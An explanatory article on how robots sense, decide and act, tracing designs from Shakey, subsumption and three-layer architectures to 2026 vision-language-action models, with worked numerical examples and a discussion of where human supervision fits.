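# How robots sense, decide and act, and where human judgement enters the loop

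## What do the sense, decide and act stages of a robot do?

A robot is a machine that measures its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with motors and then measures again. Robots weld car bodies, move goods around warehouses, assist surgeons and carry passengers through cities. Some have a person at the controls throughout, others run for hours with nobody watching, and many fall in between. A person's place in this cycle affects what they can still change when something goes wrong and who should be held responsible for any harm.

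In the sense stage, a robot takes readings from sensors, devices such as cameras or laser scanners that convert a physical quantity into a signal. It turns these readings into a state estimate, its best current figures for its own position and speed and for the things around it. The decide stage uses that estimate and a goal to choose an action or a plan. (Many authors call this stage "plan", "think" or "process".) The act stage carries out the choice through actuators, the motors, brakes or hydraulic cylinders that convert energy into movement. Each action changes what the sensors measure next, and the stages repeat. Engineers call this cycle the control loop.

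"Decide" implies nothing about a mind here. A cart that brakes whenever a number drops below 3 has a decide stage.

### What counts as a robot

Roboticists often define robots by these stages. In *On autonomous robots*, Bekey (2001) defines a robot as a machine that senses, thinks and acts, and distinguishes robots from software agents by their physical bodies. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, adds learning to the list. *Robotics* (2021), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) vocabulary for the field, instead defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that travels, handles objects or positions them.

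Legal scholars have adopted much the same idea. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, defines robots as artificial systems that sense, process and act on the world, and illustrates the limits of the definition with machines that lack one stage. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act on the world. A remote-control car with a camera senses and moves, but the person holding the controller does the processing. Each stage is a matter of degree, so the boundary between robots and other machines is not sharp. For instance, people on Earth direct much of what a Mars rover does, but its own software may block a command that would send it over a cliff.

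Neil Richards, a scholar of internet law, and William Smart, a roboticist, define a robot differently, as a constructed system that displays "both physical and mental agency" but is not biologically alive (quoted in Herbert Burkert's 2014 review for Jotwell). This matches the three stages only loosely, since "mental agency" has to cover both sensing and deciding. According to Blackman's (2012) notes on their presentation of the paper, in *We Robot Conference*, the agency is sometimes only apparent, and robots lie on a continuum from complete human control to full machine initiative. Richards and Smart also warn against what they call the Android Fallacy. The more a robot looks and behaves like a person, the more readily people credit it with free will and the less they hold its designers responsible.

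Calo thinks it arbitrary to deny that a system acts just because it has no physical body. He imagines a projected figure that walks around a room, talks to visitors and orders takeaway food on credit. Balkin (2015) goes further in *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo, and declines to draw a sharp line between robots and other AI agents, arguing that a good definition depends on its purpose. That seems right. Whether a motor was involved may not matter to a lawyer working out who pays for a loss, but it matters to anyone asking whether a person could have stepped in, because a moving mass needs time and distance to stop.

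*The Essence of Winning and Losing*, a briefing by US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes a similar cycle, familiar to soldiers and managers, of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The first two steps together roughly correspond to the sense stage. Boyd gives most weight to orientation, the interpretation that shapes what a person notices and does.

### One cycle of a warehouse cart

Take a driverless cart rolling down a warehouse aisle at 2 metres per second, with a laser scanner that sweeps the aisle ten times a second. The cart covers 0.2 m between one sweep and the next. Somebody is standing in the aisle ahead. (The figures in this example are invented, and round enough to check by hand.)

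The scanner sends out pulses of light and times their return. Light takes about 67 nanoseconds to reach an object 10 m away and come back, so a timing error of two-thirds of a nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 10 cm. The cart's software therefore uses a prediction as well as the reading. After the previous sweep, it estimated that the person was 10.2 m away. The cart has since rolled 0.2 m closer, so the software predicts a distance of 10.0 m. The new reading is 9.6 m.

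Engineers call the combining of such sources sensor fusion. A standard method, the Kalman filter, weights each source according to how far off it tends to be. The yardstick is variance, the average squared error. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 0.04 (a typical error of 0.2 m) and the reading a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 0.1 m). The gain is the share of the disagreement that the filter settles in the reading's favour:

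gain = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8

estimate = 10.0 + 0.8 × (9.6 − 10.0) = 9.68 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 0.04 = 0.008

The typical error is now about 0.09 m (a variance of about 0.008), smaller than that of either source. If the two errors are independent, no other weighting gives a smaller variance. An even split would have given 0.0125, and the scanner alone 0.01.

The uncertainty then grows again before the next sweep, because the person may take a step and the cart's wheels may slip. If this adds 0.032 to the variance, the next prediction starts from 0.04 again and the gain stays at 0.8 on every sweep. That addition allows for an unpredicted movement of about 0.18 m in a tenth of a second, a brisk walking pace.

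In the decide stage, the cart chooses whether to brake. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2 m to stop from this speed, so its designer might have it brake whenever a person is less than 3 m away. A rule like this, which maps what the robot observes to what it does, is called a policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand, as here, or train one on data. At 9.68 m, this policy keeps the cart rolling.

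A few seconds later, the cart comes within 3 m of the person. In the worst case, it crosses that line just after a sweep, and the next sweep detects the person at 2.8 m. If computation takes another tenth of a second, the cart travels another 0.2 m before it starts to brake. Braking takes 2 m, so the cart stops 0.6 m short of the person, who has not moved.

Braking belongs to the act stage, which has a smaller loop inside it. A sensor on the axle measures how fast the wheels turn, and a motor controller adjusts the current, perhaps a thousand times a second, until the measured speed matches the commanded one. *Robotic Systems Architectures and Programming*, a handbook chapter by Kortenkamp and Simmons, describes robots that have to respond on scales from millisecond feedback to tasks of minutes or hours. A single cart can easily run three such loops at once, for its motors, obstacles and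 route.

Feedback is this use of a measured result to correct the next action, and a controller that uses it is a closed-loop controller. An open-loop controller sends its commands without checking the result. If the cart's wheels run at 2 metres per second for five seconds, it should travel 10 m. If the wheels slip by 3 per cent, it travels 9.7 m, and an open-loop controller does not detect the 30 cm shortfall.

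Shortfalls like that add up, as they did for Shakey, a wheeled robot that researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built and ran between 1966 and 1972. Shakey estimated its position from the movements of its stepping motors, and the error grew as it drove. As Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017) recount in *Shakey*, the team had fitted the rooms with dark baseboards that the robot's camera could pick out, and used them to correct the estimate. Changes in the surroundings are a more serious problem than errors in position. Kortenkamp and Simmons say that carrying out a plan without sensing is dangerous when the surroundings can change, and a warehouse aisle with people in it changes all the time.

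### The designer's choices inside the sense stage

The cart brakes for a person only if its software has classified a cluster of laser returns as a person. Legs, loose pallet wrap and a cloud of dust can produce similar clusters. Detection software commonly scores how closely each cluster resembles a person, then classifies it as one if the score passes a threshold set by a designer.

A toy model shows what the designer is trading. Suppose an empty aisle produces scores that average 0 and a person produces scores that average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1 around a bell curve. At ten sweeps a second, three possible thresholds give these results:

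| Threshold | False alarm in an empty aisle | Person present but missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about every 4 seconds | 1 sweep in 32,000 |
| 3 | about every 74 seconds | 1 sweep in 740 |
| 4 | about every 53 minutes | 1 sweep in 44 |

With the threshold at 2, the cart hardly ever misses anyone but is useless for moving goods. Raising the threshold to 4 makes it work well as a cart, but it then misses a person on more than 2 per cent of sweeps. Only a better sensor or better software that moves the two averages further apart can improve both columns at once.

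Each missed sweep uses up 0.2 m of the 0.6 m margin left by the braking rule, so it takes three misses in a row to use it all. With a threshold of 4, that would happen about once in 85,000 tries if misses were independent. But misses tend to repeat, because dark, matt trousers reflect as little laser light on one sweep as on the next. Three in a row would therefore be more common than that, especially for people wearing such trousers.

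Decision theory can be used to pick the threshold once somebody has said how bad a miss is compared with a needless stop. Suppose a person is present on one sweep in a hundred. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold with the lowest expected loss in this model is 3.0. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, it is 2.2. That ratio is a judgement about how much delay a person's safety is worth, and it can't be derived from the laser data. The designer makes this judgement, knowingly or not, before anyone steps into the aisle.

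The fusion step involves similar choices. The designer sets the variances, and one who rated the scanner as no better than the prediction would have got a gain of 0.5 and put the person at 9.8 m. Many filters also discard readings that are too far from the prediction, in case the sensor has glitched. A common cut-off is three times the typical disagreement, or 0.67 m for this cart. Somebody who steps out from between two shelves causes this kind of sudden jump, so the filter would discard the reading unless its designer had provided for new arrivals. Several human judgements therefore affect what the decide stage receives, whether that is the figure 9.68 or no person at all.

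### Automation, autonomy and stages that run together

An automated machine does a task in a way that a person fixed beforehand, while an autonomous machine chooses what to do based on the situation it finds. ISO's vocabulary defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the draft that ISO's catalogue lists as the next edition, keeps that wording.

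One warehouse cart follows a strip of tape on the floor from the loading dock to the packing station. A second cart is given only a destination, and takes a different aisle when a spilled pallet blocks the first. According to the ISO vocabulary, the tape-following kind is called an automated guided vehicle, and a separate committee writes the standards for it. The difference between the two carts is one of degree, because a tape-following cart with a scanner on the front also responds to its surroundings, if only by stopping.

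"Autonomy" can refer to how much a robot chooses for itself or how little it needs a person, which causes some of the confusion around the word. According to the *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the main definition among researchers who study people and robots together is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention. By that definition, the tape-following cart is highly autonomous if it runs all night in an empty building, although it chooses almost nothing. ISO's note on the term is safer because it mentions both the quality of the decisions and independence from people, and either can increase without the other.

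The three stages are harder to separate in a real robot than in a description. Kortenkamp and Simmons observe that many robot systems lack clean boundaries between their parts, which makes it hard to say exactly which architecture a given robot has. The cart's motor controller, for example, runs a complete loop of measuring, choosing and adjusting within the act stage. A robot can also act in order to sense, as when it turns its camera to get a better view before it moves.

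The draft ISO vocabulary calls compliance, the way a robot gives when something pushes against it, passive when it does not depend on sensor feedback and active when it does. A gripper with soft rubber fingers can close around an egg without crushing it, with no sensor or software involved. A rigid gripper can do the same with a force sensor and a program that eases off in time. An engineer made the first gripper's "decision" in advance by choosing the rubber, while the second gripper's program makes it at every grasp. Policies trained on data can remove the boundaries between the stages altogether. Some use a single neural network to turn camera images into motor commands, with no intermediate figure like 9.68 m for an engineer to read and check.

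## Why did the simple sequence give way to layered designs?

Between the 1960s and the 1990s, roboticists disagreed about how much a robot should work out before it moves and how much it should store about its surroundings. Their answers affected how well robots coped with change and what a person could do once a robot was running. The differences are clear when a robot has to fetch a cup from a table 6 m away while somebody walks about the room.

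### Shakey's model and planner

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, drove among large painted boxes in a few rooms, and a computer controlled it by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), which reprints the main parts of the project's technical reports, describes experiments in which the robot's world model began as 170 logical statements. One of them, INROOM(BOX1, RCLK), meant that box 1 was in the room with the clock on the wall. Others gave the size of each box, the positions of the doors and the probable error in the robot's position.

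The planner, a program called STRIPS, treated every action as a set of changes to these statements. To go through a door, for example, the robot had to be next to it and the door had to be unblocked. Going through the door deleted the statement that the robot was in the old room and added one that it was in the new room. STRIPS worked backwards from the goal. It looked for an action that would make the goal true, turned that action's unmet requirements into new goals, and continued until it had a sequence that could start from the current state.

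Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plan. After every action, it used the model to find the latest point in the plan from which the remaining steps could still work, and continued from there. It could therefore repeat a step that had gone wrong, or skip one that had become unnecessary by chance. If the plan could not continue from any point, PLANEX returned control to STRIPS, which made a new plan.

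The team tested this by typing an order to block a doorway with a box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan that took Shakey through two doors and ended with a push. While Shakey was on its way, the researchers put an extra box in front of the second door. Shakey's camera routine detected that the path was blocked, estimated the new box's size and position, and added it to the model. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work with a different pair of doors, and Shakey took a longer route and completed the task.

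That is impressive for a robot of its time, but the surroundings made the task easier. The researchers had chosen the paint, lighting and floor tiles to suit the camera. The model listed only one room's contents as unknown, and the extra box turned up in that room. Elsewhere, the software decided when to take pictures on the assumption that Shakey would never meet a new object. If somebody had walked into one of the other rooms, Shakey might well have detected them only with its touch sensors.

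### What went wrong with sense-plan-act

By the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought a mobile robot should have separate systems for sensing, planning and execution, joined by a world model like Shakey's. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat calls this approach sense-plan-act and identifies two features. Information flows one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors, and carrying out a plan is like running a computer program. Running a program is easy compared with writing one, so researchers spent nearly all their effort on planning and world modelling.

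Shakey doesn't fit the sense-plan-act description very well. Its camera routine changed the model halfway through a plan, so information did not flow only one way. Kuipers and colleagues describe it as the first robot with layered control software. In the same paper, Peter Hart, one of its builders, writes of a chasm between planning for a physical robot and just printing out a plan. Sense-plan-act better describes what the field concentrated on after Shakey.

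Gat identifies two ways in which the approach fails, and the cup task illustrates both, using invented numbers. One is that planning can take so long that the plan no longer matches the room. Suppose the robot photographs the room and spends 20 seconds planning. Its plan goes around the person: roll 3.5 m, turn 62 degrees, roll another 3.5 m, close the gripper. At a slow walk of 1 metre per second, the person can cover 20 m in that time and could be anywhere in the room when the robot sets off, including on the planned route.

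The other failure occurs when a step does not turn out as expected. Say the person walks in front of the robot and a touch sensor stops it 1 m before the end of the first leg. A robot that runs its plan like a program still moves on to the next step. It turns 62 degrees in the wrong place, rolls 3.5 m and closes its gripper a metre away from the cup, because the remaining steps assumed it had completed the first leg. PLANEX would have caught this failure, since it checked the model between steps.

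Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome", because somebody had to chase the robot and hit its emergency stop button when it took a wrong turn. That person was the only part of the system that compared what the robot was doing with what it was supposed to do.

### Subsumption: layers of simple behaviours

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead divides the software into behaviours, such as avoiding objects or wandering, each with its own path from sensors to motors. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called this design a subsumption architecture. The builder starts with a complete robot that can do one simple thing, tests it thoroughly, and then adds new abilities as layers on top without altering the original system.

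Every layer consists of small modules, each of which is always in one of a short list of states and moves to another when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Wires carry the messages, and the modules share no memory. A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways:

- Suppression works on a module's input. The higher layer's message takes the place of the usual one, which stays blocked for a set time.
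- Inhibition works on a module's output. The higher layer blocks outgoing messages for a set time and puts nothing in their place.

Brooks listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding contact up to making plans and reasoning about how objects behave. His robot had the lowest two and part of the next.

Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything. It treats every object the sonar detects as pushing the robot away with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, then adds up the pushes and moves the robot in the resulting direction. A separate module halts the robot if something is directly ahead. Level 1 makes the robot wander by picking a new heading every ten seconds or so. It adds the pushes to that heading and sends the result to the motors in place of level 0's own command. Level 2 picks a distant open spot and replaces the wandering heading with one towards that spot.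 The lower layers can still push the robot off course, so level 2 tracks how far the robot has moved and corrects the heading.

The robot does all this without working out a sequence of steps in advance. It stores very little, mainly a current goal and a running total of its own movement. Brooks (1990) explains why in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, writing that "the world is its own best model". A robot that senses the room often enough doesn't need a stored copy, which can go out of date.

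The approach worked very well for navigation. The robot ran for several hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles deliberately moved slowly. When people walked in front of it, the robot took a detour and still reached its goal. According to Gat, robots of this kind sped around the lab while the planning robots were still working on their plans. The design also degrades gracefully, because the lower layers keep producing sensible movement when a higher layer is too slow to respond.

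In the cup task, suppose the cup pulls the robot forward with a strength of 1 and a person at distance d metres pushes it away with a strength of 1/d². If the person is 1 m away, ahead and 45 degrees to the left, the pull and push add up to a heading 67.5 degrees to the right, and the robot swerves around them without needing a plan that could go out of date. But if the person stands directly between the robot and the cup, the push grows from 0.25 at 2 m to 1 at 1 m, where it cancels the pull and the robot stops. Brooks's robot similarly got stuck when a sonar error put its goal behind a wall. It sat still until another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new goal.

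A person could influence this robot by being an obstacle. Two people walking towards it could herd it through doorways and between rows of disk drives.

### Herbert and the limits of subsumption

The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, built at MIT to collect empty soda cans. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes how it ran over 40 behaviours on 24 processors in an ordinary office with people moving around. The behaviours sent each other no messages. One used a laser to find a can and drove the robot until its arm was lined up with the can. The arm behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search for a can once the wheels had stopped. The hand closed whenever something interrupted a light beam between its fingers. Brooks points out that this made Herbert opportunistic. If a person put a can in its hand, the arm would retract as if the robot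 had found the can itself.

Gat is much less impressed, finding no record that Herbert ever completed a whole can retrieval flawlessly and writing that no later subsumption robot matched Herbert. He isn't a neutral judge, since he had designed a competing architecture, and he concedes that Herbert was attempting something harder than its more reliable successors did. Still, Brooks's own 1990 list of unsolved problems starts with how to get more than a dozen behaviours to cooperate, and Herbert had three times that number.

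Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone tried the subsumption architecture and published a critique in 1991, which Gat quotes at length. Their main complaint is that it is not modular enough. Higher layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, can require redesigning the whole controller. They also found that a lower layer should sometimes override a higher one, while the architecture provides for the reverse.

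A further objection concerns communication through the world. They found that very similar situations can mean different things depending on the context. When Herbert's wheels were stationary, for example, a can was normally within reach, but wheels can also stop because somebody is standing in the way. A robot that remembers why it stopped can tell these cases apart. I think this is the most serious objection, because it challenges the idea of doing without memory, and better wiring would not fix it.

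Some builders kept the layers but changed how they interacted. The small robot Tooth, finished in 1989, searched for styrofoam coffee cups and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Its higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. According to Gat, Tooth and an outdoor robot with the same kind of software ran many dozens of trials without failing. But giving either robot a different job, such as having Tooth collect plates instead of cups, required a programmer to rewrite its program.

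### Three layers, sorted by what they store

Around 1991, at least three research groups arrived at much the same solution, more or less independently. They put a fast feedback controller at the bottom and a slow planner at the top, with a component in between to connect them. (Some learned models have a similar split between fast and slow parts.) Gat calls the three the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator, and argues that the number is no accident. Stored information causes trouble when it stops matching the world, so he sorts the software by what it has to store:

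| Part | What it stores | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | As little as possible, and only briefly | Runs feedback loops, such as following a wall |
| Sequencer | Memories of the past | Chooses which behaviour runs now, and responds when it fails |
| Deliberator | Predictions of the future | Plans routes and does other slow searches |

The layered design is a compromise between the two earlier positions. Sonar can miss a wall when the sound bounces off at an angle, and a robot with no memory then behaves as if the wall had vanished. A robot that remembers the wall for a few seconds does better. Predictions are riskier to store than memories, so only the planning layer, called the deliberator, makes them. It runs separately so that the robot can keep moving during planning.

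Gat's example is Alfred, a robot with twelve sonars that entered a contest in 1993. It was the only robot to complete an event that required finding a coffeepot in a maze and delivering it. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. The planner used a simple exhaustive search, which Gat counts in the design's favour because the sequencer left the planner so little to do. However, his evidence is a handful of working robots, and he does not report testing all three designs on the same task.

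In the cup task, the deliberator works out a route to the table and the sequencer starts a behaviour that drives along it while avoiding obstacles. When the person crosses the route, the controller slows the robot, or stops it if they come too close, without needing a new plan. If the person stays directly in front, a controller like Alfred's has no basis for choosing a side, so the sequencer has to choose. Alfred turned one way and then the other, through wider and wider angles, until it could move forward. If that takes too long, the sequencer can request another route from the deliberator. The sequencer also records where the robot has already looked, so that the robot doesn't search the same table again after an interruption.

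The boundaries between layers are less clear in practice. By Gat's own rules, backing up for a few seconds after a collision belonged in Alfred's sequencer. Gat put it in the controller because the motors would otherwise have kept straining against the obstacle.

### Detecting failure so that something else can step in

All of this depends on the sequencer detecting failures. Gat considers it impossible to write algorithms that never fail on real robots, so he says designers should aim for controllers that "fail cognizantly", meaning that they detect any failure to do their job. The layers above can then correct the problem.

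For example, when Alfred followed a wall, its software rejected any sonar reading much longer than the last known distance to the wall and steered by the last good reading instead. If Alfred travelled more than 2 m without a valid reading, it stopped. A controller can check a gripper in the same way. If the fingers close all the way, there is no cup between them, and the controller can report a failed grasp instead of sending the robot back across the room without the cup.

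A report like that can go to a person as easily as to a sequencer. It replaces the running researcher with someone who gets a message that the grasp failed, from a robot that has already stopped. But the rule is hard to satisfy, because a controller can only detect failures that show up in its measurements. If the sonar misses a person, the readings look the same as those from an empty room, so the controller has no failure to report and nobody gets a message.

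3T, a version of the three-layer design, included people from the start. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents*, by Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, lists accepting guidance from a human supervisor among the things 3T lets a robot do. Small monitoring programs notify the sequencer when a condition becomes true, and time limits catch actions that never finish. A robot called Chip used this arrangement to pick up hundreds of pieces of trash over many trials. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, another robot searched for people by the colour of their shirts. When the researchers tried to trick it by briefly showing the right colour, it stopped, investigated and went back to searching. Neither robot used the planning layer, so these results mostly support the lower two layers.

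The planner could take people into account in two ways. It could treat a person as an agent outside its control, work out how their actions might spoil the plan, and add steps to prevent that. It could also accept orders from a person. In the paper's example of a repair robot on a space station, a supervisor adds inspections and repairs to the day's routine maintenance, and the planner combines them into one list of tasks.

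In his 1986 paper, Brooks set out to build robots that did useful work around people with "no human intervention, advice, or control". Bonasso and colleagues instead expected that a robot would normally have at least one human giving it orders. When those orders change, the planner sends the sequencer a new message, and the sequencer stops or replaces the running behaviours. A supervisor can therefore switch the robot from the cup to a plate when it is already halfway across the room, without changing the code that avoids the person walking about, provided the robot already has the skills for both tasks.

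## How do robots run by learned models decide?

Programmers wrote the rules and planning methods for the robots described so far. Since 2023, more and more robots have instead relied on a neural network trained on recorded examples. The network often takes over much of the sense stage too, because it works from raw camera images rather than a list of objects and distances. This affects how quickly a robot responds to its surroundings and how much a person can find out about why it moved.

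Engineers call such a network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a Google model from July 2023. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The web data can help a robot handle a kind of cup that doesn't appear in the recordings.

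### From camera images to a chunk of motion

Take the robot that fetches a cup, and give it an arm with seven joints and a gripper. At each decision, the VLA receives the latest camera images, the instruction "pick up the cup" and the current joint positions. It returns a short series of future actions, called a chunk. Each action might consist of eight numbers, a target for every joint and one for the gripper. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as:

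π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ] and Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁]

Here oₜ is the robot's observation at time t, which consists of the images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ and the joint positions qₜ. Aₜ is the chunk of h actions. The policy π gives each possible chunk a probability, and the robot carries out one chunk drawn from that distribution. The same observation can therefore lead to different movements on different attempts.

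The probabilities come from demonstrations. People guide a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until it gives a high probability to the movements they made. Nobody writes a rule like the warehouse cart's "brake below 3 m", so there is none to look up afterwards.

RT-2 divided each part of a movement into numbered steps and produced the numbers as if they were words. Many newer models work differently. For example, π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in several passes into a smooth motion (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026, *VoxelSBFL*). Conventional motor controllers then follow the resulting targets.

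GR00T N1, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, produces actions in chunks of 16 and runs 120 actions a second, so each chunk lasts about 0.13 s. The model computes each chunk from a single view of the room, which takes another 0.064 s, so by the end of the chunk the robot is acting on a view about 0.2 s old. The model runs open-loop during a chunk, although the motor controllers beneath it still use feedback. This is a small-scale version of the 1980s approach of planning first and moving afterwards, but a chunk is so short that a person walking at 1 metre per second covers only 13 cm before it ends.

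Other robots use much longer chunks. The humanoid in *CLIFT* (2026), which runs Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device, plans 1.6 s of movement and makes a new plan only after finishing the last one. A separate controller keeps it balanced in the meantime. But a person can walk 1.6 m in that time, enough to go from out of reach to right beside the arm, while the VLA's targets for the arm stay the same. Developers can shorten the delay by running only the first part of each chunk before computing the next, but this takes more computation.

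A robot that waits for each new chunk pauses between movements. If it computes the next chunk while moving, the new chunk may not match the old one, and the arm jerks when it switches. A method called real-time chunking prevents both problems. A robot using π0, for example, carries out 50 actions a second in chunks of 50. Computing a chunk takes 73 milliseconds, during which the robot carries out about four actions from the old one. Real-time chunking copies those four into the start of the new chunk and generates the other 46 to continue smoothly from them, using the rest of the old chunk as a guide. The four copied actions last 80 milliseconds and cannot respond to anything in the newest picture.

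### One network, two modules or a hierarchy

The simplest design is a single network that turns observations directly into actions, as in RT-2 and π0.

GR00T N1 instead joins a slow vision-language model to a fast action module. The model interprets the scene ten times a second and passes the action module a vector (a long list of numbers), which the module uses to produce 120 actions a second. Developers train the two parts together, and the numbers take on their meaning during that training. Helix, from the company Figure AI, has a similar split. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a slow model that passes a vector to a policy running 200 times a second.

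In a hierarchy, the upper model passes down something a person can understand. Hi Robot, for example, takes an open-ended request such as "clear the table" and produces subtasks such as "pick up the cup" for a separately trained π0 model. Other hierarchies pass down a path drawn on the camera image. Kadam and Parsa split the policy into two factors:

π(Aₜ | o₀…ₜ) = π_low(Aₜ | Iₜ, qₜ, zₜ) × π_high(zₜ | I₀…ₜ, ℓₜ)

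The subtask is zₜ. The upper model chooses it from the instruction and all the images so far, and the lower model chooses a chunk from the subtask, the current images and the joint positions. (Strictly, the product is the probability of that subtask and that chunk together. To get the probability of the chunk alone, one would add up the products for every possible subtask.)

According to this formula, the lower model never receives the original instruction. Suppose somebody asks for the cup and adds "mind the cat", but the upper model passes down only "pick up the cup". The cat may still appear in the lower model's images, but the model doesn't receive the warning about it.

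In the formula, only the upper model has access to past observations. Most VLAs use only current observations, so they can't distinguish situations that look identical but call for different actions, a weakness Hartley and Pipitone also found in subsumption robots. The MemER system addresses this by having the upper model select and keep important past images. The upper model runs about once a second and the lower one about twice.

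These categories overlap. π0.5, the successor to π0, is a single network, but it writes out a subtask before it produces any actions.

### How fast the models run

Kadam and Parsa collected the speeds that developers report, including these:

| Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT-2 (2023), largest version | 1 to 3 decisions a second | Google's AI chips in the cloud, over a network |
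| π0 (2024) | 73 ms per chunk; up to 50 actions a second | One desktop graphics card (RTX 4090) |
| GR00T N1 (2025) | Reasoning at 10 Hz, actions at 120 Hz | One data-centre graphics card (L40) |
| Gemini Robotics (2025) | About 250 ms from input to action; 50 actions a second | Main model in the cloud, action decoder on the robot |

The models cannot be ranked from these figures because the units and hardware differ, but the progress since RT-2 is still clear. At 2 metres per second, the warehouse cart would have travelled 0.7 to 2 metres between RT-2 decisions.

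A robot can act at a high rate and still respond slowly to something new. The first Gemini Robotics model sent 50 commands a second but took a quarter of a second to turn a new picture into movement. In that time it sent about a dozen commands based on older pictures, and the cart would have rolled half a metre.

Two of the four models also ran at least partly in the cloud, so their speed depended on a network connection. One navigation system compensates for network delays of up to 6 seconds by running a large VLA on a remote computer and a small correcting network on the robot. In trials among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision 85 per cent of the time; in the rest, it collided or failed to arrive.

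### Gemini Robotics 2

Google DeepMind released three robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes what each one does. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning) talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks progress. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA that turns each step of the plan into movement and can control an entire humanoid. On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot, without a network connection.

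*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, describes a model that outputs only text, so it cannot move a motor directly. Instead, it sends instructions to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which it calls as a tool, just as it can call a web search. The previous generation worked the same way. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), somebody asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. The higher-level model checks the weather forecast and tells the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into movements that last a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe.

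ER 2 does the work that Gat gave to the deliberator and the sequencer, including detecting failures. It has to recognise that one step is finished before it can send the next instruction. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of this ability. In the first, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20 per cent complete to 80–100 per cent. It chose the right level 57.4 per cent of the time, more often than the competing models tested. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, so ER 2 clearly recognises something about progress, but it was still wrong on more than two frames in five.

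In the second test, ER 2 had to identify the exact moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3 per cent, and its answers were off by 0.96 s on average. If the coffee poured at, say, 50 ml a second, stopping that late would put an extra 48 ml in the cup.

Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better than its predecessor and other leading models on a benchmark for detecting nearby people. They also found that it halted a humanoid when a person was close and let it resume only once the area was clear. These results are encouraging, but doing better than other models doesn't establish how often a robot fails to stop or how far its arm travels before stopping. In the model card, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. In an undated web page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company also describes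 its earlier models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Google DeepMind does not expect the VLA to provide this protection alone either. Its model card for the smaller VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), recommends combining the VLA with a reasoning model, conventional controllers that avoid collisions, and safety mechanisms built for the particular robot.

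### General-purpose models as robot controllers

Researchers have since tried controlling robots with a general-purpose AI model that had no training on robot movements for the task. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra received camera images and specified a target position for one or both of the robot's hands. Conventional software then moved the arms there and returned new images.

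Over 2,100 attempts, Astra averaged a 22.5 per cent success rate, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best of the 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The comparison is not entirely even, because Astra received written descriptions of each task that the other policies did not. However, nobody had trained Astra to control these robots. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 reached 0.9 per cent with the same set-up.

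Astra succeeded mostly at tasks that depend on understanding. It arranged blocks to form the largest number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no leaderboard policy reached 5 per cent. But it built a tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, against 79 per cent for the best policy. In one attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. When the team tried Astra on real robots, some of its actions damaged equipment.

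Other tests found the same weakness. *VICTR* (2026) had Astra plan 1 to 3 seconds of motion at a time on a real two-armed robot, and found that physical execution was the bottleneck. An obvious remedy is to let Astra decide what to do and a VLA handle the movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team from the robotics company Galbot, combined Astra with π0.5 in this way. The combination reached 48 per cent, but on only some of the RoboDojo tasks, so the figure is not directly comparable with 22.5 per cent.

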